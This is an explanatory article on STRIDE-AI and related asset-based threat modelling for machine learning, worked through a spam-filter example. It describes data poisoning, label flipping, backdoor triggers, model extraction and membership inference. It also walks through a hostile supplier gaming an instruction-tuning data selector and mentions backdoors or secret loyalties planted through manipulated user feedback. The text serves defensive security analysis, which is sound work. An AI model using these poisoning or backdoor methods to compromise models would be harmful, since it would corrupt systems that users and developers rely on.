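# Asset-based versions of STRIDE for machine learning: STRIDE-AI and related methods

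## STRIDE and the parts of a machine learning system that need protecting

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of security threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg defined it at Microsoft for conventional software, and security engineers have since applied it to other fields, including healthcare applications and, more recently, machine learning. In machine learning, software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Several methods now check each part of a machine learning system, such as its datasets, labels and trained models, against the six threats. The main one is STRIDE-AI, which Mauri and Damiani (2022) set out in full in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, after a shorter conference paper in 2021.

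All of these methods build on threat modelling, the older practice of checking a system's design for security problems while the design can still change. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, of Microsoft's security staff, explain in *Threat Modeling* why it needs separate attention. A flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing hardly matters in ordinary use, but an attacker will set up exactly the conditions that trigger it. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020) warns against treating threat modelling as a review that a security adviser leads just before a product goes live.

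An email company's spam filter can illustrate the vocabulary. Users press a button to report a message as spam or to move one out of the spam folder, and the company retrains the filter on those reports every week.

An asset is anything in the system worth protecting, either for its own value or because it protects or leads to something else of value. Users' private mail has value in itself, while the file of spam reports matters mostly because next week's filter is trained on it. A threat is a general description of a harm that could befall an asset, such as an outsider changing the reports. A vulnerability is a weakness that leaves the asset open to that harm. For example, the company might count every report equally, whoever sent it. An attack is a specific technique that carries out the threat, as when a spammer opens two thousand accounts, sends advertisements to them and marks each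 advertisement as legitimate. A control is a measure that blocks the attack or limits the damage, such as ignoring reports from accounts less than a month old.

*AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), a report from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, quotes a sentence from the risk-management standard ISO 27005 that uses most of these terms: risks emerge when "Threats abuse vulnerabilities of assets to generate harm for the organisation". The spam filter is also a realistic target. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, lists spam classification, in 2008, among the first targets of attacks on training data.

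### The six categories

Each STRIDE category is the violation of one property that a secure system should have. Shostack (2007), in *STRIDE chart*, published the pairing that Microsoft used to teach its developers, with a short definition of each threat. Applied to the spam filter, it comes out like this:

| Threat category | Security property | Meaning | In the spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Impersonating something or someone | A spammer's server poses as a bank's |
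| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code | An intruder edits the stored spam reports |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Claiming not to have performed an action | An employee who exempted a sender from filtering denies it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone with no right to see it | An outsider reads stored mail |
| Denial of service | Availability | Denying or degrading service to users | A flood of huge messages stalls the filter |
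| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Gaining capabilities without proper permission | An ordinary user reaches the retraining controls |

Microsoft calls the first property authentication, while Mauri and Damiani call it authenticity. They also give their own definitions of all six properties for machine learning.

The categories are deliberately broad. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* (2007) describes them as rough classes of threats, as distinct from vulnerabilities, and adds that many won't matter for a given component. For example, information disclosure matters a great deal for an email server but little for a routine that plays sounds. Working through the six categories therefore produces a list of possible harms, and analysts must investigate further to find out whether the system is actually vulnerable to any of them.

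The STRIDE categories also overlap. In Hernan and colleagues' worked example, a fictional company collects sales figures from a list of its salespeople's machines. Deleting a machine from the list stops that salesperson from registering sales, which looks like denial of service. They call it tampering and tell readers not to worry about the terminology. Machine learning has the same ambiguity. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft's guidance for such systems, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) liken ruining an entire training set to a denial of service, although the attacker does it by tampering with data. Two analysts may well put the same problem in different categories. That does little harm within a single project, where it matters more that the problem is recorded, but it makes the tables of different methods harder to compare.

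### STRIDE per element

An analyst can't tell from STRIDE's six categories alone where to look for threats. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* describes how teams at first held a large meeting and asked what the spoofing threat was for every part of the system, then the tampering threat, and so on. This proved too haphazard, and the method improved when the teams noticed that some categories apply only to some kinds of parts.

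The resulting procedure, STRIDE-per-element, starts from a data flow diagram, a drawing that uses four kinds of element. External entities are the people and outside systems that deal with the software but lie beyond its designers' control. Processes are running programs, data stores are files and databases, and data flows are data in motion between the other elements. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, which separate the parts that the designers trust from the parts they don't. The standard chart then shows which threats to consider for each element:

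| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Yes | | Yes | | | |
| Process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data store | | Yes | If it holds logs | Yes | Yes | |
| Data flow | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |

Elevation of privilege is blank for data stores because a data store only holds data and does not run with any privileges. Tampering is blank for people because it makes no sense as a software threat against them, although a person can be impersonated or deny having done something. Microsoft's accounts differ on whether repudiation applies to data stores that serve as logs. Hernan and colleagues leave repudiation out for all data stores, but the later Microsoft account includes it for logs because an attacker who floods a log with entries can afterwards deny what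 the log would have proved.

For a simple spam filter with one outside sender, one filtering process, one message archive and two data flows, the chart produces seventeen questions, or eighteen if the archive holds logs. An analyst can work through them in an afternoon, which is much of the method's appeal. The evidence that it works is more limited. Hernan and colleagues report that in nearly every case at Microsoft it revealed a design issue that might otherwise have gone unnoticed until much later, but they give no figures and concede that there is no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. They also acknowledge that securing every component separately does not prove the whole system secure, since threats often appear only when the components are combined.

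### Why an element is not an asset

Suppose the email company keeps its raw messages, their spam or not-spam labels, and the trained filter's weights on one storage server. The weights are the numbers that determine the filter's verdicts. A data flow diagram would show that server as one data store. Hernan and colleagues advise merging similar elements that share a technology and a trust boundary, which is a sensible way to keep the diagram readable. The chart then gives three threats to consider for the server: tampering, information disclosure and denial of service.

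The answers to those questions differ for the messages, the labels and the weights. Mauri and Damiani list the ways in which each can fail. Raw data fail when they don't represent the domain, for example because the company gathered only English-language mail. Collecting more data doesn't help if the selection is still biased. Labelled data fail when somebody deletes enough items, adds enough false ones or flips enough labels. Weights fail when they produce poor verdicts, and an attacker can also use them as a covert channel to hide information in the filter's output. An analyst who writes only "tampering: storage server" records none of these failures. The assets also need different controls. Encrypting the server keeps a thief from reading the mail on it, but doesn't stop a stranger from sending the filter thousands of test messages and working out its weights from the verdicts.

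Other assets have no element at all. A diagram of the filter as it runs today shows mail coming in, a process that reads the weights, and a verdict going out. It does not show the messages used to train those weights, which still affect every verdict. The company may have deleted those messages or never held them, since organizations routinely acquire training data and trained models from third parties. Mauri and Damiani point out that an attacker can manipulate training data well before deployment, a route that does not exist in conventional software because it does not learn from training data. Some assets would not fit into any diagram, such as users' safety and their trust in a system's outputs, which Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* counts among the things to protect.

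How far this counts against the diagram is debatable. Microsoft's 2019 guidance includes a review question about whether a team trains on input from users. The Shostack + Friends Blog suggests restating it as an instruction to draw a data flow diagram that includes the training data. Marshall and colleagues already include training data stores, and the systems that host them, in the scope of a threat model. A team can therefore draw the training pipeline next to the running product, which restores most of the missing stores. But the team would then ask the same three generic questions about each new store as about any other data store. According to the same blog post, a STRIDE-centred analysis probably would not discover perturbation attacks, in which small changes to an input alter a model's output, unless the analysts had special training. Knowledge of how a dataset or a set of weights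 can fail has to come from outside the chart, and a list of assets and their ways of failing is one place to keep it.

### The lifecycle, its assets and the common attacks

Such a list needs an order, and Mauri and Damiani take theirs from the machine learning lifecycle, which they divide into five stages.

In data management, the email company collects messages (raw data), then cleans and converts them into a form that a learning algorithm can use (pre-processed data). The conversion usually involves features, which are measurable properties of a message, such as how often a certain word occurs. In model learning, the company combines the messages with their labels (labelled data), and a learning algorithm produces a trained model by adjusting the filter's weights until its classifications match the labels as closely as possible.

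Model tuning sets the hyper-parameters, the settings that govern training, such as how strongly each error changes the weights. The company checks the result on validation data that it collected separately, and may enlarge the training set with altered copies of existing messages, known as augmented data. In model deployment, the filter runs on live mail, and the assets are the deployed model and its inferences, meaning its verdicts. In model maintenance, the company watches for declining accuracy and retrains the model when necessary. To help detect a decline, it may keep held-out test cases of special interest, such as password-reset emails that must never go to the spam folder.

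Each stage feeds the next, so damage at one stage spreads to later ones. A false label that enters during model learning still affects the deployed filter, and by then nothing in the filter identifies that label. The stages also form a loop, because users' reactions to this week's verdicts become next week's labels.

Five attacks come up again and again in this literature. The definitions follow the glossary of Vassilev and colleagues:

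- Poisoning is interference with a model during training, for instance by inserting malicious data or altering the training process.
- Label flipping is a form of data poisoning in which the attacker can change only the labels.
- A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning after which the model gives an output of the attacker's choosing whenever a particular trigger pattern appears in the input.
- Model extraction is the recovery of details of a model's architecture or parameters.
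- Membership inference is working out whether a particular record was in a model's training set.

These attacks require different kinds of access. Poisoning and label flipping happen during training. To use a backdoor, an attacker usually has to plant a trigger in the training data and later present it to the finished model, for example as an odd string of characters in a subject line. Model extraction and membership inference can require only permission to query the deployed model. Because of membership inference, even deleted data can need protection. A company may have erased a user's letter years ago, but a stranger may still be able to establish that the filter was trained on it.

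### ENISA's list of 2020

Much of this inventory goes back to ENISA's 2020 report on threats to AI. ENISA defines an asset as anything that has value to an individual or organization and therefore requires protection. The report's annex describes 72 assets in six groups: 10 kinds of data, 11 entries under models, 8 actors, 13 processes, 16 tools and parts of the computing environment, and 14 artefacts, including access control lists, model architectures and even the business model. For each asset, the annex lists which of the twelve lifecycle stages it belongs to.

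Mauri and Damiani use the same six groups, and Damiani was in the working group that advised ENISA. They identify failure modes for only three of the groups (data, models and artefacts). The two lists differ in some details. ENISA puts augmented data under pre-processing, while Mauri and Damiani put it under tuning, and ENISA makes feature selection a separate stage. Some entries also overlap, since a labelled dataset is normally training data as well. ENISA called the mapping of assets an ongoing task that would need time to mature.

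ENISA also described 74 threats and listed the assets each one affects. It called STRIDE one of the most prominent threat modelling methods, but grouped its own threats under eight other headings, including nefarious activity, outages and disaster. It left others to match the assets to STRIDE's six categories.

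## How STRIDE-AI gets from an asset to a threat

In Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI, an analyst lists a system's assets, asks how each one could fail, decides which security properties the failure would violate, and looks up the STRIDE category for each property. This analysis is part of a five-step process that follows ENISA's earlier one almost word for word: state the security properties the system should have, survey the system, pick out the assets that matter, identify threats to them, and check whether known attacks show the system to be vulnerable. The first step is already done, because STRIDE-AI always uses the same six properties: confidentiality, integrity, availability, authenticity, authorization and non-repudiation. Mauri and Damiani call these the CIA3-R hexagon, where "A3" stands for the three properties that begin with A.

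Mauri and Damiani work through data (eight assets), models (six) and artefacts (four), but not the other three asset groups, which are actors, processes and tools. Their only comment on tools is that a training library needs integrity and authenticity to ensure that nobody has altered its code, and availability to ensure that it finishes by the deadline. An email company worried about a dishonest employee or a careless labelling procedure can still use the method, but it has to do that part of the analysis itself.

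### Functions, failure modes and effects

The question of how an asset could fail comes from failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. Military engineers used it first, and the aerospace, nuclear and car industries took it up later. For each part of a design, engineers write down the ways it can fail (its failure modes) and what would follow from each, then score the failures by severity. Mauri and Damiani's version has four steps:

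1. The owner of each asset category lists the functions of every asset in it. Each asset's list must differ from the others in at least one function.
2. "Action managers" write down what each function depends on, including the functions of other assets. These links form a function network.
3. The action managers name the defects that could impair a function, and give each defect at least one cause or effect. The defects are the failure modes.
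4. Security analysts map the failure modes to threats, using STRIDE.

Mauri and Damiani divide the work this way to narrow the gap between security practitioners and AI experts. A data scientist can finish the first three steps without knowing what spoofing means. The second step looks the most promising for machine learning, because a function network for the spam filter would show that the weights depend on the labels, which depend on users' reports. Unfortunately, Mauri and Damiani don't include an example of such a network.

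STRIDE-AI includes a list of questions to help whoever runs the session with the first three steps. Some cover the asset's functions: what it is for, what it must not do, what happens at its interfaces, and what standard of performance it has to meet. Others cover how it could fail at its intended function or perform an unintended one, how someone could misuse it, and what has gone wrong with it before. The questions on effects trace a failure from the asset to the next level up, then to the whole system and the end user, and cover harm to users and breaches of regulations.

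The most important question for security is what the asset must not do. A model can do everything it is supposed to do and still leak its training data, so an engineer who looked only for malfunctions would miss the leak. Mauri and Damiani's answers to this question include the rule that a model's parameters should not reveal information about the training data.

In *STRIDE-AI* (2021), Mauri and Damiani listed failure modes without any of these questions, which they added in a longer paper the following year. Even there, they answer only the questions on functions and failure modes and set aside the study of effects. This leaves out a step, because they also write that they associate the effects of a failure with STRIDE threats. The last step, from property to threat category, is a lookup in a table of six pairs. Getting from a failure to a property takes judgement, and they give no rule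 for it. Their tables list the properties at stake for each asset but not which failure mode endangers which property, so a reader who disagrees with an entry first has to reconstruct the reasoning.

### Validation data from start to finish

Validation data make a good test because their purpose is simple. They provide an unbiased check on the model while the company tunes the training settings, and they help prevent over-fitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones. In early stopping, a common safeguard, the company measures the model's error on the validation data after each pass through the training data and ends training if that error rises too much.

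For the spam filter, the company starts FMEA by identifying the function of the validation messages, which is to show when to stop training. In the second step, it notes what this function depends on: correct labels on the validation messages, collection of those messages separately from the training messages, and a sensible stopping rule.

In the third step, the main failure mode Mauri and Damiani identify is manipulation of the labelled items, and they add that a single modification may be enough to stop training early. To check this, suppose the company keeps 1,000 messages for validation and stops training as soon as the number misclassified rises. After the fourth pass the filter gets 37 wrong, including an advertisement for watches that it classifies as ordinary mail. On the fifth pass it learns to catch the advertisement and nothing else changes, so the count falls to 36 and training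 continues.

Suppose an intruder relabels the advertisement as legitimate before training begins. After the fourth pass, the filter's mistake matches the false label, so the company counts 36 errors. After the fifth, the filter classifies the advertisement correctly, but the company scores it as wrong and counts 37. Training stops because the measured error has risen. This leaves the company with 36 real errors per thousand messages, when further training might have brought them down to 15. One false label can therefore be enough, but only if the intruder picks the right message and the company stops training after a single bad pass. A company that waited for several bad passes in a row would have kept training.

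The misleading error count causes the company to end training early, so the filter is weaker than it should be and users find more junk in their inboxes. In the fourth step, the analyst identifies two threats from this. An unauthorized person changed information used in training, which violates integrity, so the first threat is tampering. The filter also does its job badly, which violates availability as Mauri and Damiani define it, so the second is denial of service. These are the two categories they list for validation data.

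An analyst using Microsoft's chart for data stores would have quickly found both categories, along with information disclosure. In this case, STRIDE-AI also describes what the tampering would involve, which suggests restricting who can edit validation labels and choosing a more patient stopping rule. In their 2021 paper, Mauri and Damiani also suggest removing outliers from the validation data. They observe that the adversarial items these attacks generate look quite different from genuine data, though the work they cite is about detecting adversarial training examples. Removing outliers might well miss the watch advertisement, which is ordinary spam with the wrong label.

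### Six properties redefined for machine learning

Everything in the last step depends on what the properties mean. Mauri and Damiani argue that analysts have to adapt them to the ways in which machine learning assets fail, and they give these definitions:

| Property | Definition in STRIDE-AI |
|---|---|
| Authenticity | A model verifiably generated the output it delivered |
| Integrity | Unauthorized third parties cannot change or add to information used or generated in the model's lifecycle |
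| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model generated its output |
| Confidentiality | Using the model for an inference exposes nothing except the input and output |
| Availability | The model answers its inputs with useful outputs that nobody would mistake for random noise |
| Authorization | Nobody without permission can submit inputs to the model or see what it returns |

Only integrity, as defined here, plainly covers datasets. The other five definitions describe a model in use. Yet Mauri and Damiani assign authenticity to raw data and labelled data, neither of which is the output of the model under analysis. The obvious fix is to define data as authentic if they come from their apparent source. ENISA's wording already allows this, since it refers to the genuineness of "the data or results". Authorization needs a similar fix, because Mauri and Damiani assign it to raw data and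 model parameters, where it presumably means permission to read or change them.

STRIDE-AI also comments that authentic results can be trusted, which goes beyond the table's definition of authenticity because it implies some confidence that the predictions are valid. If a filter wrongly marks a bank statement as spam, the verdict is authentic by the table's definition, because the filter really issued it, but it might not be by the comment. An analyst should keep to the table, because a control such as a digital signature can prove where a verdict came from but can't make it correct.

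Non-repudiation is hard to distinguish from authenticity, since anyone who can verify that a model produced an output can also refute a denial. In conventional STRIDE, the category concerns people who deny their own actions. Machine learning has many such cases. For example, a contractor might deny having supplied a batch of false labels. Mauri and Damiani's definition doesn't cover this case, although their general description of repudiation, in which an attacker deletes the record of a transaction to deny it took place, would.

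The word "unauthorized" makes the definition of integrity hard to apply to poisoning. The spammer with two thousand accounts uses a button that the company offers to every account holder. NIST's (2025) catalogue of attacks describes real campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to poison its spam filter, and sending an email requires no special permission either. A team using STRIDE-AI would do well to read the definition as covering contributions that are allowed but made in bad faith. Otherwise, it may leave the most common way to poison a spam filter uncategorized.

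Availability differs most from its ordinary meaning. A conventional service is available if it responds, but Mauri and Damiani require useful outputs, and explain that the boundary the model has learned between its categories should be "essentially correct". A drop in accuracy therefore counts as denial of service. They set two thresholds, that outputs be useful and that they be clearly distinguishable from random ones, and a model can meet the second without the first. If half of all incoming mail is spam, a coin toss gives the right verdict half the time. A spam filter whose accuracy falls from 99% to 80% is still clearly better than a coin toss, but it misfiles one message in five, and most users would call it useless.

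NIST also classes poisoning as an attack on availability when it broadly degrades a model, and as an attack on integrity when it changes predictions on only a few chosen inputs. In NIST's example of an availability attack, the attacker trains a spam filter on spam containing many words from legitimate mail. The filter then blocks so much legitimate mail that people can't use the filter.

Still, the label "denial of service" can mislead a security engineer into thinking of spare servers and traffic limits, which don't help against a poisoned filter. For that, NIST lists cleaning the training data and using more robust training methods. It would help to record in each case whether the model has stopped answering or started answering badly.

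### Failures that nobody caused

FMEA developed around machinery, where most failures involve no attacker. Mauri and Damiani accept that failure modes can come from either a system's design or adversarial intent. But STRIDE's categories require someone who spoofs, tampers or denies, so it isn't clear what the result means when an analyst maps a failure with no attacker to one of them.

The clearest example is selection bias, as when the email company gathers only English-language mail and its filter then does badly on Portuguese. Portuguese speakers lack useful outputs, which counts as a loss of availability, so the lookup returns "denial of service" even though nobody has attacked anything. Mauri and Damiani also list other ordinary mistakes: preparing the data before splitting off the test portion, which leaks test information into training; tuning data augmentation so badly that accuracy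 falls; and choosing an unsuitable learning algorithm. They list denial of service as the threat to the system's written requirements, but report that no direct attacks on requirements are known.

The category is more useful if the analyst takes it as a prompt to ask what somebody would have to do to cause the failure deliberately. Mauri and Damiani give the example of companies that have reportedly published biased data on purpose, hoping that competitors would train on it and end up with worse products. Biased data can be an accident, but asking the question helps the analyst see how it could also be an attack. The category can also be read as a description of the damage, whoever or whatever caused it. That reading is harmless, but it adds nothing to the violated property, and "threat" loses its usual meaning.

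The conditional reading has a drawback: the category that describes the damage often differs from the one that describes the attack. A rival who slips thousands of English messages into the company's collection causes denial of service by tampering, or by spoofing if the rival poses as ordinary users. Controls have to work on the attack, so an analyst who has identified denial of service still needs to identify how it would be caused. Some failures also have no plausible attack behind them. It's hard to imagine an intruder trying to make the company choose a mediocre learning algorithm, for example.

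Other catalogues separate intentional threats from unintentional ones. ENISA lists unintentional damage and malfunctions under separate headings from nefarious activity, and repeats a threat under more than one heading when it can happen either way. Marshall and colleagues at Microsoft distinguish intentional from unintentional failures, as Mauri and Damiani note. NIST leaves out design flaws that cause failures without an adversary.

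Separating mistakes from attacks matters when a team ranks its problems. Mauri and Damiani suggest ranking by factors such as severity, frequency and detectability. A company can check a sample of messages to estimate how often its staff mislabel them, but it can't estimate the frequency of attacks this way, because an attacker chooses when to try and may try harder after a failure. An extra column for the cause (accident, attacker or either) would let a team keep the whole FMEA list, which is useful in itself, without scoring mistakes as though they were attacks.

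### A formal definition of confidentiality

Mauri and Damiani develop one property mathematically. DS is the set of all possible messages, and C is the set of categories, here spam and not spam. The company takes a sample S of the messages and labels each one, which gives a function f from S to C. The labelled messages are the training set, so f can stand for it too. Training on f produces the model F, a function that assigns a category to every message in DS.

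Suppose the company replaces one entry e in f with a random entry r and trains a second model, F′, on the result. The training set f is confidential if, for any entry e, an observer of F can infer the same information about e as an observer of F′ could. Since the company didn't use e to train F′, anything people can infer about e from F′ doesn't depend on e being in the training set.

This requirement differs from the one in the table of definitions, where confidentiality meant that using a model exposes nothing except the input and output. Suppose a model answers certain queries by repeating a private letter from its training set. It meets the table's definition because it exposes only an input and an output, but it does not meet the formal one, because a model trained without the letter would not repeat it. Dwork's 2006 paper *Differential Privacy*, which Mauri and Damiani cite for their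 definition in 2021, draws the same contrast with secure function evaluation, a branch of cryptography that protects data except for what the computed function itself reveals. NIST notes that even when cryptography keeps data secret throughout training, people who query the finished model may still extract the data.

Mauri and Damiani give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each new message x the label of the most similar message in the training set S. Formally, F(x) = f(pₓ), where pₓ is the point in S closest to x and f(pₓ) is its label. Because the training set is part of the model's definition, a company that gives such a model to an outside service also gives it every training message.

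Even an outsider who can only send queries may learn a good deal about the training data. For example, suppose a spam filter gives each message the label of the training message closest to it in percentage of capitalized words. It has three training messages, two legitimate ones at 10% and 40% and a spam message at 90%, so its threshold for spam is 65%, halfway between 40% and 90%. An outsider who sent the spam message already knows its percentage. She can find the threshold by testing messages with more and more capitals, then calculate that the nearest legitimate message, which she never saw, is at 2 × 65 − 90 = 40%. If the company had replaced that message with a legitimate one at 20%, the threshold would have been 55%, so F and F′ disagree about every message between 55% and 65%. The message at 10% is safer from her because it doesn't affect the threshold.

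Comparing two versions of the data, F and F′, is a sound choice because it isolates what one person's entry adds, which a designer can limit. Dwork proves that no useful database can make the stronger guarantee that access to it teaches nobody anything new about an individual. In her example, a database gives the average height of women by nationality, and somebody already knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can now work out Gross's height, even if Gross is not in the database.

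### How large a difference to allow

Mauri and Damiani don't say how similar F and F′ have to be. Read strictly, "the same information" means that nobody could tell the two models apart, however many queries they sent, which is too strong a requirement for any model that learns.

Under the strict definition, replacing one training entry with a random one never changes the model's behavior, which implies that the model is independent of its data. If the company's n messages are replaced one at a time, the filter trained on the resulting n random entries behaves exactly like the original. Applying the same replacements to a hospital's archive of the same size produces the same filter, so the archive and the company's messages must have produced identical filters to begin with. The argument holds only if the property applies to the intermediate training sets as well as the first, but a company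 that wants the guarantee before it knows what its users will report must require that anyway.

A usable definition needs a tolerance, and differential privacy has one, the parameter ε (epsilon). Dwork considers a randomized procedure K, which could be a training algorithm that makes some random choices and outputs a model. K is ε-differentially private if, for all datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one element and for every set S of possible outputs,

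Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S].

When ε is 0.1, one person's entry can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.105, or about 11%. When ε is zero, the probabilities must be equal, as in the strict reading.

The same chain of replacements shows how small ε can usefully be. Each replacement can multiply a probability by up to e^ε, so replacing all n entries can multiply it by up to e^(nε). For 100,000 messages and an ε of one in a million, that is again a factor of only 1.105. Two entirely different archives would produce almost the same distribution of filters, so the company would have learned almost nothing from its mail. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, also from 2006, makes the general point that if ε is far below 1/n, nobody can usefully approximate any statistic about the database. At an ε of 0.1,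 the bound for a complete change of data is e^10,000, which leaves ample room for a learning algorithm's output to depend on the data.

They also show how to stay within such a limit. Suppose the company wants to publish how many of its 100,000 messages are spam. Replacing one message changes the count by at most one. The company can add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which shifts the count by ten on average when ε is 0.1. No observer can then learn much about any single message, and the published total is still accurate to within a small fraction of a percent.

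Besides the tolerance, differential privacy differs from STRIDE-AI's definition in what it describes. Mauri and Damiani applied confidentiality to the model in 2021 and to the training set in 2022. Dwork's definition applies to the learning algorithm that produces the model from the training set, and covers every dataset the algorithm might receive. This is better because the same messages can be safe under one learning algorithm and exposed under another. The algorithm must also involve randomness. Plain nearest-neighbour classification has none, so replacing an entry can change the probability of a particular model from one to zero, which no finite ε allows.

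The analyst still has to choose a value for the tolerance, ε. NIST reports that organizations often pick a large ε to preserve accuracy, and that the 2020 US census release used 19.61. The corresponding factor is about 330 million. The real leakage may be far smaller than this worst-case limit, but a bound that loose gives little assurance by itself. NIST therefore recommends measuring the leakage too, for example by planting artificial records in the training set and checking whether the model's output reveals them. It also warns that differential privacy protects training data but offers no guarantee against model extraction, so the analyst needs a different definition of confidentiality when Mauri and Damiani assign it to a model's parameters.

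They say that the formal definition applies to validation and augmented data as well as to training sets, but their table of data assets doesn't list confidentiality for labelled, validation or augmented data. An analyst who relied on the table would never ask whether the spam filter reveals the messages it was trained on.

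## Which threats STRIDE-AI assigns to data, labels, features, weights and deployed models

Mauri and Damiani spread their mapping over three tables, one each for data, models and artefacts. Combined, they look like this, where "Yes" marks a threat category that applies to the asset:

| Group | Asset | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
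|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Requirements | | | | | Yes | |
| Data | Raw data | Yes | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | Pre-processed data | | Yes | | | Yes | |
| Data | Labelled data | Yes | Yes | | | | |
| Data | Augmented data | | Yes | | | Yes | |
| Data | Validation data | | Yes | | | Yes | |
| Data | Held-out test cases | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |
| Data | Inferences | Yes | Yes | | | Yes | Yes |
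| Models | Pre-processing algorithms | | Yes | | | Yes | |
| Models | Hyper-parameters | | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models | Learning algorithms | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |
| Models | Model parameters | | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models | Trained models | | Yes | | | Yes | |
| Models | Deployed models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Artefacts | Model architecture | Yes | | | Yes | | |
| Artefacts | Hardware design | | | | Yes | | |
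| Artefacts | Data and metadata schemata | | | | Yes | | |
| Artefacts | Learned data indexes | | Yes | | | | |
| | **Total** | 5 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 13 | 5 |

Among the artefacts, the architecture is the plan of the whole pipeline and its connections. The hardware design turns a model into a circuit. Schemata define what each field in a dataset means. A learned index is a small model that predicts where a record sits in a file, so the database does not have to search for it.

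### Why denial of service comes up most often

Of the 108 cells, 44 have an entry. The eight data assets have 20 of these, the six model assets 19, and the four artefacts only 5.

Mauri and Damiani's definitions of the six properties explain most of the pattern. They count a model as available only if its outputs are useful. Almost anything that goes wrong with data or a model makes the outputs less useful, so 13 of the 14 data and model assets have an entry for denial of service. The exception is labelled data, which is odd because bad labels are one of the best-known ways to ruin a model. Tampering is common because their definition of integrity covers all information that the lifecycle uses or generates.

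Under a literal reading, authenticity, non-repudiation and authorization apply only to deployed models and inferences. These account for 5 of the 11 entries under spoofing, repudiation and elevation of privilege. The other 6, for raw data, labelled data, hyper-parameters, model parameters and the architecture, depend on a broader reading of authenticity or authorization.

Mauri and Damiani don't extend non-repudiation in this way, so only the deployed model has an entry for it. Even under the literal definition, inferences should have one too, because they are the output that nobody should be able to deny.

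The artefacts have few entries because Mauri and Damiani treat them mainly as designs that could reveal information. For example, somebody who observes a chip in operation may be able to estimate the parameters of the model built into it. The learned index is an exception, because its only entry is tampering. This entry comes from index poisoning, in which an attacker targets the data distribution that the index has learned. Mauri and Damiani also write that the index can disclose how the data are distributed and that its performance can degrade, but they list neither confidentiality nor availability for it.

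### Raw data

STRIDE-AI assigns four threats to raw data, which are spoofing, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For the email company, these could mean that someone contributes messages under a false name, a thief copies the archive, the archive is too unbalanced to train a useful filter, or an employee without clearance opens it.

Mauri and Damiani do not list tampering, even though they describe an attacker who "stealthily modifies raw data" to get a desired response from a model in use. They cite *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), but in that paper the attacker modifies the query, meaning the input to a finished model. One of its examples is noise on an X-ray image that changes a model's prediction from normal to abnormal. This attack belongs with deployed models, because the X-ray is an input and not part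 of the data that the developers collected. Siva Kumar and colleagues also classify the attack as a compromise of integrity, which Mauri and Damiani leave out.

The raw data row needs an entry for tampering even if the example is moved to the right row. An intruder could edit the company's stored messages before anyone labels them, and the definition of integrity plainly covers that.

### Labelled data

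STRIDE-AI lists spoofing and tampering as the threats to labelled data. A small share of bad data can do a lot of harm. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers added malicious samples, at a rate of 8%, to a dataset for predicting doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The dosage changed by about 75% for half of the patients.

*Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026) considers a company that filters its training data instead of using everything it receives. The company is fine-tuning a language model on instructions paired with good answers. It has its own clean records and accepts more from outside suppliers, one of which is hostile. It trains only on a fixed number of records that a selection program rates as most useful.

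The supplier writes many candidate records, scores them with a replica of the selection program, and submits the ones that score best. It can't know the real cutoff, which also depends on the clean records and the size of the budget, but it only needs to know which of its own candidates rank highest. The supplier's difficulty is that a record must score well with the selector and still change the model. The procedure takes little compute because it needs only one pass and no trained attack model. It also assumes less than most poisoning research, in which the bad records go straight into training. The company's advantage is that it can use the list of chosen records to measure how the selector treats the poison before training anything. To do this for each supplier, it must track where every record came from.

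Some attackers don't need to be suppliers. *AI Integrity* (2026), which covers backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, notes that attackers could gradually shift a model's behaviour by manipulating the feedback that AI developers collect from users, without breaking into any internal system. Attackers could misuse the email company's spam button in the same way.

The labelled data row omits denial of service, although the first attack Mauri and Damiani describe there targets availability. In this "append attack", the attacker adds random samples until no model trained on the data can produce anything meaningful.

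Adding randomly labelled samples is an inefficient way to corrupt a filter's training data. Suppose the company has 100,000 correctly labelled messages and an attacker adds 100,000 similar ones, choosing each label by tossing a coin. Half of the new labels are right by chance, so 150,000 of the 200,000 labels (75%) are correct. A filter that follows the majority among similar messages still learns the right answers. Even after 900,000 additions, 55% of the labels are correct. An attacker who always chooses the wrong label needs only 100,000 additions to produce a tie.

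More recent work treats denial of service as a normal aim of attacks on training data. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) defines it as an attempt to stop training from converging on a model. In one version of its threat model, the attacker can alter up to *n* training samples, within set limits on the changes to features and labels. The attack is label flipping if the limit on feature changes is zero, and a clean-label attack, which checking labels wouldn't reveal, if the limit on label changes is zero.

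The attacker in this threat model knows all the training data, the model's design and its parameter values at every step. This assumption makes sense for a proof of safety, since a guarantee against such an attacker also holds against anyone who knows less. It doesn't show how often real attackers could do what this one can.

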